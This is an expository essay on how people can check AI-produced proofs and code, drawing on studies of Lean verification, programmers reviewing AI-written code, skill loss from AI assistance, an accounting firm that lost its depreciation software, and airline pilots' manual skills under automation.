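An invented example shows why proofs are hard to check. The theorem is that if n² is even, then n is even. The proof reads: "Let n be even, so n = 2k for some whole number k. Then n² = 4k² = 2(2k²), which is even." The algebra is correct and the theorem is true, so testing numbers will never expose a problem. But the proof assumes that n is even, which is what it was supposed to show. It proves only the converse of the theorem, that even numbers have even squares.

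A student can expose the fault by applying the same argument to a false statement, such as "if n² is a multiple of 4, then n is a multiple of 4." If n = 4k, then n² = 16k², which is a multiple of 4, so the argument seems to work again. But the statement is false, because 6² = 36 is a multiple of 4 and 6 is not. This test doesn't take much skill at writing proofs, but a student has to suspect the argument before thinking to try it.

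Selden and Selden (2003) asked undergraduates to decide whether purported proofs established a theorem. According to Osano's summary, the students could judge poorly and might rely on surface features such as format, symbols or apparent authority instead of the logic. An AI's proof usually has all these features whether or not it is valid.

The finding supports Osano's warning that people may not be able to verify what an AI writes. It gives weaker support to the claim that only someone who could have written a proof can judge it, because Osano does not report whether the students who could prove the theorem were better judges. Osano concludes, more modestly, that judging proofs takes mathematical knowledge that students have to develop somehow.

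Students may also not realize how little they understand. Osano cites research that found only a weak correlation between students' confidence in their understanding of technical material and their measured understanding. *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* reports a similar gap among students and staff at a German university who answered four mathematics problems of increasing difficulty. Accuracy fell from 95.2 percent on a simple percentage problem to 47.8 percent on an optimization problem, where participants' belief that their answers were right exceeded their accuracy by 34.6 percentage points. The surveys had 21 to 36 participants and no control group, so they cannot show that AI caused the overconfidence.

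### Practicing with AI and working without it

Experiments on mathematics practice give some support to Osano's rule about construction, although none involved university mathematics. Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils. Some practiced with an unrestricted tutor based on the language model GPT-4, while others used a version that gave hints but withheld answers. Osano reports that pupils with the unrestricted tutor did better during practice than pupils who had never had a tutor, but worse on a later exam taken without it. Pupils who used the version with hints did not show the same harm.

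Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, describe that result more cautiously, saying the hints only partly mitigated the harm. Their own three experiments tested American adults, recruited online, on fraction problems and reading comprehension.

In the first experiment, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, such as (7/8 − 1/2) × 5/6. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. It already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to do alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

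| Experiment | People analyzed | Solved alone, AI group | Solved alone, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably larger than the true effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but people in the AI group could reach that threshold by copying. In total, exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group, so weaker participants were more likely to remain in the AI group. The second experiment excluded people using an unaided pretest, and the gap fell to 6 points. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping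 was not.

How participants used the AI may also matter. In the second experiment, 61 percent said they had mainly asked for answers, and they later solved 65 percent of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, almost the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The 37 people who said they had not used it at all solved 89 percent, 12 points more than the control group. Since the control group had no AI either, that difference must come from chance or from the kind of person who chooses not to use it. The low score of those who asked for answers may have a similar explanation.

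These experiments show that people may produce worse work alone after an AI has worked for them, much as some third graders learned fewer multiplication facts with a calculator. The sessions lasted about 15 minutes, and Liu and colleagues tested people immediately afterward, so the results don't show whether the effect would last a day or build up over a degree. The AI also had the correct solutions, and the experiments did not test whether people became worse at catching an AI's mistakes.

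### Having a computer check the proof

Users could avoid some of this risk if judging a proof took less mathematics. A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. In Lean, one such program, a person or an AI writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small core program, the kernel, accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. Lean would reject the argument about even squares at its first line, which treats n as even when the theorem assumes only that n² is even and the proof has not yet shown that n is.

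A user can run Lean's kernel on a proof without following any of its steps. A proof written in Lean therefore has an independent check, just as the factors of 8,633 do.

In October 2026 an OpenAI model used Lean to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about a logic problem called 3-SAT. Few people could have judged the result unaided. The problem lists conditions such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true" and asks whether any assignment of true and false to the n variables satisfies them all. Anyone can check a proposed assignment, but there are 2ⁿ to search, and the hypothesis held that the time needed in the worst case must grow exponentially with n.

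The model found a faster algorithm. Trying it on examples could not refute the hypothesis, because the claim covers every possible formula and concerns how the running time grows, so a proof was needed. The model found one on October 16 and OpenAI checked it in Lean the next day, according to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*. OpenAI published the proof on October 26. Two days later, Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) called it the week's big news in a post titled "The Exponential Time Refutation" on *Computational Complexity*, their blog on the theory of computing.

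Formal proof in this field had recently looked out of reach. In *Respect the P v NP Problem*, a June 2026 post, Fortnow advised readers not to waste their time using Lean on P versus NP, one of the field's central questions. He also complained that he could not get an AI to write a complete Lean proof of even a trivial fact.

Formal checking has also become much faster. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (Cook, 2026) starts from a rule of thumb that a person needs 40 hours to translate a page of an undergraduate textbook into a formal language. If a page of research takes 20 times as long, translating OpenAI's 166-page proof about the equations of fluid flow would have taken 132,800 hours by hand. OpenAI's system did it in 17 hours. The factor of 20 is a guess, but without it the figure would still be 6,640 hours. Few people would pay for that much work, so until recently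 a mathematician who wanted an ordinary proof checked had to find someone able to read it.

Experts already rely on Lean proofs to know that a theorem is true before anyone has explained why. In 2016 Henry Yuen proved a theorem and left open a stronger version, which OpenAI's model later proved. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen presumes that the proof is correct because there is reportedly a Lean version, but he expects to need time to digest it. According to a September 2026 post on Computational Complexity, mathematicians have begun to use Lean proofs as time-stamps, to claim a theorem before they write an explanation that others can follow.

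### Reading the statement

Lean confirms that the code proves the theorem in the file, which may not be the theorem somebody wanted. Suppose a student asks an AI for a Lean proof that n is even whenever n² is even, and the AI writes the theorem the wrong way round. Lean accepts the proof, because even numbers do have even squares. The student will be misled unless they read the theorem's statement and notice that it is reversed. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) says that people still have to do this reading and decide whether the theorem answers a question that matters.

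The reader also has to know what the proof assumes. An author can write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and mvidmar's *The AI Architect* explains that this means the step is assumed, not proved. Anyone can search a file for that word, but checking added axioms takes more judgment. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* offers a "machine-verified proof" that P ≠ NP, meaning roughly that computers cannot quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. The file contains no "sorry", but it adds two axioms, which Mintpath describes as classical results with published proofs. If either axiom claims more than the published result, Lean will still accept the proof, even though it may establish nothing.

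An assumption can also appear in the theorem itself. In May 2026 the company Logical Intelligence used AI to translate a ChatGPT-written paper into Lean. The paper gave a counterexample to a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, two mathematicians who read the code found it proved only that the counterexample works if a certain deep theorem of number theory holds. The code was correct, but it did not yet include a proof of that theorem. A full version followed a month later.

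The Exponential Time Hypothesis has two versions. The standard one sets a minimum exponential rate that no algorithm can beat. *Weak exponential time hypothesis*, by a3nm, defines the weaker one as the claim only that no single algorithm beats every exponential rate. The standard version would be false and the weaker one true if there were a separate algorithm to beat each rate, growing ever more complicated, but no single algorithm that beat them all. OpenAI's model found a single algorithm that beats every rate, so its proof refutes both versions.

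Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* notes that the Lean proof also establishes a slightly weaker limit on the running time than the written paper does. The weaker limit is still enough to refute the hypothesis, but it means Lean has not confirmed every claim in the paper.

Reading such a statement takes knowledge, because the definitions of an algorithm and its running time are complicated, but it does not take the ability to produce the proof. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who helped formulate the hypothesis, are helping to lead an outside examination of the refutation. They had not refuted it themselves, but few people are better placed to say whether a formal statement expresses what they meant. The strong claim is therefore false for proofs in Lean. Someone who could not have produced the proof can judge it by checking the statement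 and its assumptions, while the kernel checks the steps.

For the fishery, Lean could only confirm that rK/4 is the largest sustainable catch under the logistic equation. The equation and the value of K would be assumptions in the theorem, and someone who knows about fish would still have to judge them.

Deciding whether a theorem matters also takes knowledge of the field. According to Aaronson (2026), a computer scientist, the new algorithm's running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n). For a million variables, √log n is about 3.7, so, ignoring constants, the algorithm would need about e^270,000 steps. Nobody can run it on hard problems of that size. The result still matters because hundreds of papers had used the hypothesis to set limits on how fast computers can solve other problems, as The Tribune's *AI models have produced proofs challenging major theories in maths, computing, physics*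 reports. Researchers now have reason to look again for faster algorithms in areas such as databases and computational biology.

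## Programming with AI: what tests catch and what needs a reader of code

Programmers can check some things about code without reading it. A compiler, which translates code into machine instructions, rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language. Running the program shows whether it crashes. Programmers write *tests* to find out whether its answers are right. These run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the correct ones. Once somebody has written the tests, anyone can run them, whether a person or an AI wrote the code.

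Tests are a partial independent check because, unlike a machine-checked proof, which covers every case, they cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an untested case, let in an attacker, or be so badly organized that nobody can safely change it.

*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that Python projects' own tests caught 5 of 29 known bugs. An AI given a description of each bug and its fix wrote tests that caught 20, but only after someone had already found the bugs. The figure of 5 probably understates how well tests work, because programmers fix many faults as soon as a test fails, and those faults are less likely to end up in a collection of known bugs.

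### A timetable that passes its tests

Suppose a gym wants a program that combines overlapping classes in a room into one block and keeps all other classes separate. An AI writes this Python function:

```python
def merge(classes):
    blocks = []
    for start, end in sorted(classes):
        if blocks and start <= blocks[-1][1]:
            blocks[-1] = (blocks[-1][0], max(blocks[-1][1], end))
        else:
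            blocks.append((start, end))
    return blocks
```

The function takes the classes in order of starting time. If a class starts before or exactly when the last block ends, the function adds the class to that block. Otherwise, the function starts a new block.

| Classes | Correct result | Function's result |
|---|---|---|
| 9–11 and 10–12 | 9–12 | 9–12 |
| 9–10 and 11–12 | 9–10 and 11–12 | 9–10 and 11–12 |
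| 9–10 and 10–11 | 9–10 and 10–11 | 9–11 |

If the gym tests only the first two rows, the function passes. The third row shows the fault. The function uses `<=`, meaning "less than or equal to", where it needs `<`.

To see this in the code, a reader has to know what `<=` means and that the gym wants back-to-back classes kept separate. If the gym instead wanted to know when the room was free for cleaning, the same code would be correct to return 9–11. A manager who can't read Python could also find the problem by entering two back-to-back classes, but would have to think of trying them. Asking the AI for more tests may not help, because an AI that has misunderstood the rule could write a test that expects 9–11.

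Security faults are harder to find by testing, since they often come from something left out of the code. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) reports that AI assistants write code that works but leaves out security measures unless someone asks for them. A login page can admit every real customer, and so pass its tests, while also admitting an attacker who types something no customer would. To test for such faults, somebody has to know what attackers try. The paper cites an earlier finding that, in high-risk scenarios, about 40 percent of the code produced by the AI assistant GitHub Copilot was exploitable.

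### Programmers looking for the fault

The timetable example simplifies a task from *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026). In that study, 36 programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent, an AI that edits the code itself. In two tasks, the agent's code contained a fault that the built-in checks missed. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

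Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden faults. Only 1 of 12 fixed the timetable, while 9 of 12 fixed a billing program that ignored refunds. In 65 of the 71 cases, they did more than run the built-in checks, but these extra checks were often too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five cases, they produced evidence of the fault but did not recognize it. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 for 34 of the 43 faults they failed to fix.

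Beginners fixed 17 percent of the faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and all had rated their own skill. This fits the weak claim that checking draws on some of the knowledge needed to produce the work. But being able to write the code did not guarantee noticing its faults, since the advanced programmers could presumably have written these short functions themselves and still left 43 percent of the faults in place.

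In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge assertions, which are conditions that a program's output must satisfy and can serve as tests. The programmers accepted 74 percent of the correct assertions but rejected only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, which gives a score of about 0.6 on the sensitivity index from signal detection theory, where 0 means guessing. Kaufman and Murali found no link between how well programmers judged the assertions and their experience or Python expertise. This result may differ from Dissanayake and colleagues' because their participants could run the code and try their own inputs, while Kaufman and Murali's answered a survey.

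One function in the survey returned the items that two lists had in common, listing each item once. The faulty assertion would reject a correct answer if the first list contained a shared item twice. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw the assertion noticed the fault. Plain-English explanations did not improve accuracy, and explanations that left out a condition made people more confident than no explanation did. Some researchers have proposed that people review an AI's tests instead of its code, but these results suggest that reviewers would miss many faults in the tests too.

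### Learning a library with and without AI

A programmer who has always used AI may never learn to find such faults. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested a small version of this problem with 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks. They wrote a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, then wrote code to retrieve records and handle any that were missing.

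Everyone had instructions and could search the web. Shen and Tamkin also gave a randomly chosen half a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and would write a full solution if asked. Afterward, everyone took a 14-question quiz without AI on debugging, reading code, and the concepts behind Trio.

The AI group averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the other group 67 percent, according to a summary by Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works. The paper gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than the summary's 17. The effect size of 0.738 would put the average AI user at about the 23rd percentile of the other group. The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on reading code. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be chance.

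Shen and Tamkin think that people without AI learned more because they made more mistakes. The typical participant in that group ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Some errors came from misunderstanding Trio, such as passing it the result of a function call instead of the function itself. Fixing these took knowledge that the quiz tested. This would explain why debugging suffered most, but the experiment did not vary the number of errors separately from the use of AI.

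The results also varied with how people used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got code from it, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
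| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 percent, roughly the same as people without AI. Effort alone does not seem to explain the difference, since those who retyped the assistant's code by hand scored no better than those who pasted it. But people chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also points out that the groups are small and that Shen and Tamkin did not formally test the differences between them.

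AI can also improve learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes an experiment with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted a week. Again, the people who gained most had used it to explain concepts.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment took about an hour and covered one library, Trio, with a quiz minutes after the tasks. It can't show how much participants would have remembered a month later, or what they would have learned by using Trio at work, where they would have had more reason to understand it. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. Nobody had used Trio before, so the AI group's lower scores show that people learned less of a new skill (never-skilling). They can't show whether AI makes programmers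 lose skills they already have.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a variation on tic-tac-toe for a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code, while others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent users built more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code. When everyone then had to add features without the agent, the students who had used it did slightly better, apparently because they started with better programs. Among students whose first programs were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

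With the agent, novices submitted games as accurate as experts' games, so a teacher who looked only at the games could not have told novices from experts. Kevin Crowston, quoted in Lenharo's *Is AI ruining our skills?* (2026), says such people are "basically borrowing skills from the AI".

The second experiment, reported in *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026), gave novices 30 minutes to maintain code without AI. Of those who had previously used AI without restrictions, 77 percent failed, compared with 39 percent of those whose AI came with guidance meant to keep them thinking about the code.

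### Twice as many changes, with no larger share reverted

If programmers understand less of the code they submit, companies that use AI heavily might have more faulty code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that in June 2025 set a goal of using AI to double its output of *pull requests* (proposed changes to shared code). Its data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

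The company met its goal after ten months. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After allowing for company-wide changes that may also have contributed, He and colleagues estimated that AI raised the number by about 46 percent, though developers chose when to start using it. They found little sign that developers were splitting their work to raise the count, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

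Developers sometimes revert a change, which means undoing it after it has become part of the shared code. Reverts per developer grew, but more slowly than pull requests, so the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. But people were also reading less of the code. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39 to 21 percent. Automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

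A steady revert rate is good evidence that AI did not cause a surge of obvious failures. If weaker review had let through many changes that crashed the product, developers would have had to undo or repair them. But developers revert a change only after somebody notices a problem, traces it to that change and decides to undo it rather than fix it, so a security hole that nobody has found does not affect the rate.

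The revert rate can even stay the same while hidden faults increase. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 changes are faulty and developers find and revert 40 percent of them, which makes 20 reverts and leaves 30 faults. If 100 changes are faulty and they find and revert only 20 percent, there are still 20 reverts, but 80 faults remain. Nothing in the company's records shows that this happened, but the revert rate could not rule it out.

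He and colleagues also found that in the two weeks after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature. Over the whole period, however, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold while all pull requests grew 1.8-fold, and the records don't show whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. The researchers conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but that they could have missed defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. Some earlier studies they cite found that AI made code more complex, while a controlled experiment found no penalty when other developers later extended code written with AI.

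Outside this company, 89.8 percent of developers surveyed for *Technical Debt Risks in AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) said they always or often check AI-written code, although only 46 percent used automated tests. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79 percent of merged pull requests that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Both findings can be true, because developers may check their own code, but then nobody else looks for the faults they miss.

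### Does relying on AI make programmers worse at finding its faults?

No 2026 study appears to have tested whether the same developers get worse at finding faults in AI-written code after a period of relying on AI. Dissanayake and colleagues, and Kaufman and Murali, each tested people's fault-finding only once. In both studies, people who used AI more were about as accurate as people who used it less. This is mild evidence against a large decline, but the same result could occur despite a decline if the heaviest users were better programmers to begin with.

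The long-term evidence does not measure developers' skill. *Evolving with AI* (2026) tracked developers' activity logs for two years and found that AI users debugged about as often at the end as at the start, while non-users debugged less often by the end. But the logs record how often people debug, not how well. In the technical debt survey, 64.2 percent of respondents named skill degradation as a challenge, which shows that developers are worried but not that their skills have declined. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the evidence in software engineering as limited to industry activity data and self-report.

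A direct test would ask developers to find faults planted in AI-written code, randomly assign them to work with or without AI for several months, and then test them again with new faults. The main difficulty would be keeping the group without AI from using it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35 percent of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and in the next pilot, about 25 percent did so despite explicit warnings.

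## Accountants and airline pilots after long automation

Accountants and airline pilots relied on automation long before AI could write code, so researchers could study how years of automation affect a skill. In the accounting case, a firm removed its software and the staff had to work without it. In the main study of pilots, researchers switched off the automation in a flight simulator.

People who let a skill lapse can lose both a *fallback*, the ability to do the work when the machine is unavailable, and the ability to check the machine while it is running. Suppose an office uses software to produce 100 reports a day. If the software fails for a day and the staff can no longer write the reports themselves, 100 reports go unwritten and everyone notices. Suppose the software also gets one report in 1,000 wrong, which makes 25 errors in a year of 250 working days. If the staff used to catch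 20 of these errors and now catch 5, 15 more wrong reports go out each year, and no one may ever discover them.

The remedies differ too. A second program can take over when the first fails, but it helps catch the first program's errors only if somebody compares their outputs. An outside auditor can catch errors but won't write the reports during an outage.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

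Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automation weakens human operators' ability to check the machine and to take over from it, and that better automation can make the problem worse. The paper is mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to an operator, who typically has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

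Taking over from automation requires skills that the operator no longer practices. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes the output swing back and forth. After years of monitoring, the experienced operator may perform like the beginner and struggle to tell whether a fault in the plant or their own adjustments caused the swings. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators usually take over because something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than normal operation requires.

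Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can replace the human monitor, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators write down readings doesn't ensure that they pay attention, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. If a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, even a fully attentive operator can't verify those decisions as they happen, and can judge only whether they seem acceptable.

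As the machine improves, its operators get less practice. An operator who takes over every week stays familiar with the process, but one whose machine fails every five years may have almost no recent experience when it does. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training. The first generation of operators could draw on what they had learned by running the plant by hand, but their successors would not have that experience.

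Lost skill is only part of this argument. A fully skilled operator would still tire of watching a screen, and would know little about the current state of a process they had not been controlling. Bainbridge notes that operators of manual plants sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time, however much they have practiced.

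### An accounting firm without its software

*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Northern European accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which it calls AccComp. Some of the firm's accountants kept records of clients' buildings, cars and machinery and calculated their depreciation, which spreads an asset's cost over the years it is used. In 2008 AccComp bought a program for this work. Accountants entered each asset's price and a depreciation method, and the program did the calculations and filled in the tax forms.

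AccComp removed the program in 2015, after seven years of use, because managers wanted a single accounting system for the whole firm. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018), an earlier report on the same case, puts the period of use at over a decade. The new system had no special functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets, and they found they no longer knew how to do much of the work.

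The accountants had little reason to find out sooner, because the program's reports seemed right and the tax office's routine questions had become rare. When the office did ask about an unusual item, the program had often already prepared an explanation, and one accountant recalled just pasting it into the reply. The accountants were legally responsible for the reports but sent them off without examining them. The program could also explain how it had reached its figures, but they rarely looked at those explanations.

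AccComp's managers had foreseen some of the risk. They appointed one accountant as the expert who would attend outside training and tell the others about rule changes. But they only encouraged the others to train, and never assessed their skills. One accountant remembered losing interest during internal sessions because the program would apply the new rules anyway. The appointed expert left soon after AccComp removed the program.

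Even then, nobody noticed the loss for months. The program had automatically allocated the differences between assets' depreciation in the accounts and their depreciation for tax. After the switch, nobody did this, and eventually the tax office and clients asked why the balance sheets did not match. One accountant said that they "kind of didn't even know" the program had been doing it. Before the switch, the staff had asked for features in the new system, but they couldn't ask for a function they didn't know about. According to Rinta-Kahila and colleagues' earlier report, somebody had dismissed the allocation function as a luxury and left it out.

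To repair the accounts, AccComp hired consultants from the company that had sold it the program. The accountants studied tax law and the program's manual, and compared their own calculations with old client records to work out what the program had done. Managers organized workshops, made outside training compulsory and had the staff write instructions for future use. By mid-2017, roughly two years after the program was removed, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

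The evidence comes from interviews, many of them about events years earlier, and only four of the people interviewed had experienced the loss themselves. Nobody tested their skills before or after. One of the four had never done the work without the program, so her difficulty came at least partly from never having learned the skill. But the mismatched balance sheets show that the trouble was more than a feeling of being out of practice.

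### Why losing a rule-governed skill still cost something

Depreciation follows rules, and each calculation is easy to check, but the work can still go wrong. For example, a hypothetical firm buys a machine for €100,000. In its accounts, it spreads the cost evenly over ten years, but for tax it deducts 25 percent of the remaining value each year.

| Year | Depreciation in the accounts | Depreciation for tax | Total difference so far |
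|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €10,000 | €25,000 | €15,000 |
| 2 | €10,000 | €18,750 | €23,750 |
| 3 | €10,000 | €14,063 | €27,813 |

Anyone with a calculator can confirm the two middle columns. But if nobody knows that the firm must track the last one, an entry can be missing even when every figure the staff produce is right. This is an error of omission, like the missing line in a list of factor pairs. Mismatched totals may later show that something is wrong, but with hundreds of assets bought in different years, finding the missing entries means reconstructing each asset's history.

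The tax office and clients noticed the mismatch, so AccComp had a check that did not depend on its own accountants. Nobody at the company could correct the accounts, but luckily that work could wait for consultants. The skill was fungible while the program could replace it, and stopped being fungible when managers removed the program without finding another replacement.

The firm's loss of its ability to check the program is harder to assess. The accountants had stopped examining its reports, but Rinta-Kahila and colleagues describe no serious errors that the accountants missed. The main evidence that the program was right is that neither the tax office nor auditors complained. This is fairly good evidence that the program avoided the kinds of error they look for, and it suggests that losing the check did little harm for most of this period.

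The case doesn't show that AccComp should have kept its staff practicing by hand. The accountants wanted the automation back, and their team leader said that manual work on fixed assets used up nearly all the profit from outsourced accounting. A written list of everything the program did might have prevented the missing allocations for much less money. But AccComp would still have depended on the software company for expertise, and Rinta-Kahila and colleagues point out that such dependence strengthens the supplier's bargaining position.

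### Airline pilots without the automation

A pilot whose automation fails in the air can't wait for an outside expert. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who had flown an average of 17,844 hours. The pilots spent about five hours on the study, mostly in a full simulator at NASA. The simulated flights took place at Memphis, an airport new to most of them. An airline pilot working with the researchers sat beside each participant and carried out tasks on request, but gave no advice.

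To test hand-flying, Casner and colleagues had the pilots follow a programmed route first with the autopilot on, then by hand with a *flight director*, which displays the control movements to make, and finally by hand without one. During arrival, pilots strayed more than 10 knots from 4 of 48 assigned speeds with the autopilot, 11 of 48 with the flight director and 7 of 48 with neither. These differences could be due to chance. The pilots stayed on course almost every time, although only 2 of the 16 ever practiced with both aids off.

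The pilots had more trouble during a missed approach, when a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. In the paper's results table, pilots flying by hand missed 2 of 32 assigned speeds with the flight director and 12 of 32 without it, though the difference is reversed in the text. Casner and colleagues judged the hand-flying skills rusty but mostly intact.

Next, the pilots had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route and prepares each step. They used radio beacons, a method all 16 had learned thoroughly in training but none now practiced without the computer. Fifteen could still tune in a beacon and fly to it. But four failed to set the final approach course printed on their charts, seven were off by at least two nautical miles in judging where to abandon the landing, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Four read an altitude aloud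 from the chart and then failed to descend to it. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error.

The pilots mostly remembered how to work the equipment. Their mistakes came from losing track of where the aircraft was and what had to happen next. Casner told Inside Science that pilots have to build a picture of the flight and keep updating it, which he called "flat-out intellectual work".

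Finally, Casner and colleagues made instruments fail, after secretly disabling the system that warns pilots of such failures.

| Failure | Pilots who said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the problem | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed over 300 feet from their altitude |
| Heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
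| All airspeed readings were false | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 triggered the stall warning |

The pilots noticed a problem 47 times out of 48, so they could still tell when an instrument was wrong. They were worse at working out which instrument to believe and what to do. When the altimeter was faulty, 12 of them followed it and disregarded the flight director. That is the reverse of automation bias, since the automated guidance was the better source. When the airspeed readings failed, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one set it off 13 times. After the first warning, 14 correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust.

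Unlike a reviewer, who can set aside a bad report, a pilot who spots a faulty altimeter still has to fly the aircraft. Casner and colleagues did not test whether pilots would notice a flight management computer that was running but following the wrong route, so their navigation results concern pilots' ability to navigate without the computer and give little evidence about their ability to catch its errors.

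### Which part of the skill fades first

The results suggest that pilots retain practiced movements longer than the thinking that directs them. Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer with consistent findings. After four months without flying, pilots kept most of their ability to read instruments and handle the controls if they had learned it well, but they were much worse at remembering procedures and tracking what they had done.

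Casner and colleagues did not test their pilots before they began using automation, and had no comparison group that flew without it. So some of the gap may exist because navigation and diagnosis are harder than holding a course, even for pilots who practice them regularly. The 1971 experiment tested the same people before and after a break, which makes forgetting a more likely explanation.

Pilots' hand-flying skills also fade. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on an instrument approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience or time since flight school did. In *Diminishing Skills?*, an article for the Flight Safety Foundation, Gillen (2010) reports that 30 airline pilots flew five basic instrument maneuvers below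 the standard for a US airline pilot's certificate, though they believed they had kept a high degree of skill.

The apparent conflict between these findings and Casner and colleagues' result may partly reflect how each study measured performance. Casner and colleagues counted an altitude error only when it exceeded 300 feet, while *Flying the Needles* scored how far pilots deviated from the ideal approach. A pilot can fly less precisely than before and still stay within 300 feet. The wider limit matters more for passengers, but a pilot working harder to stay within it has less attention left for navigation.

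What pilots do while the automation runs may affect how much they forget. About every two minutes, an experimenter in Casner and colleagues' study asked pilots what they were thinking about. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time with the flight management computer and 5 percent without it. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off the stall warning more often (correlation 0.76). Perhaps they had stopped following the computer's work and so lost practice at doing it themselves. But the study had 16 pilots and did not experimentally vary their attention, so the correlations could also arise because some people are generally less attentive.

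### Rules and advice on flying by hand

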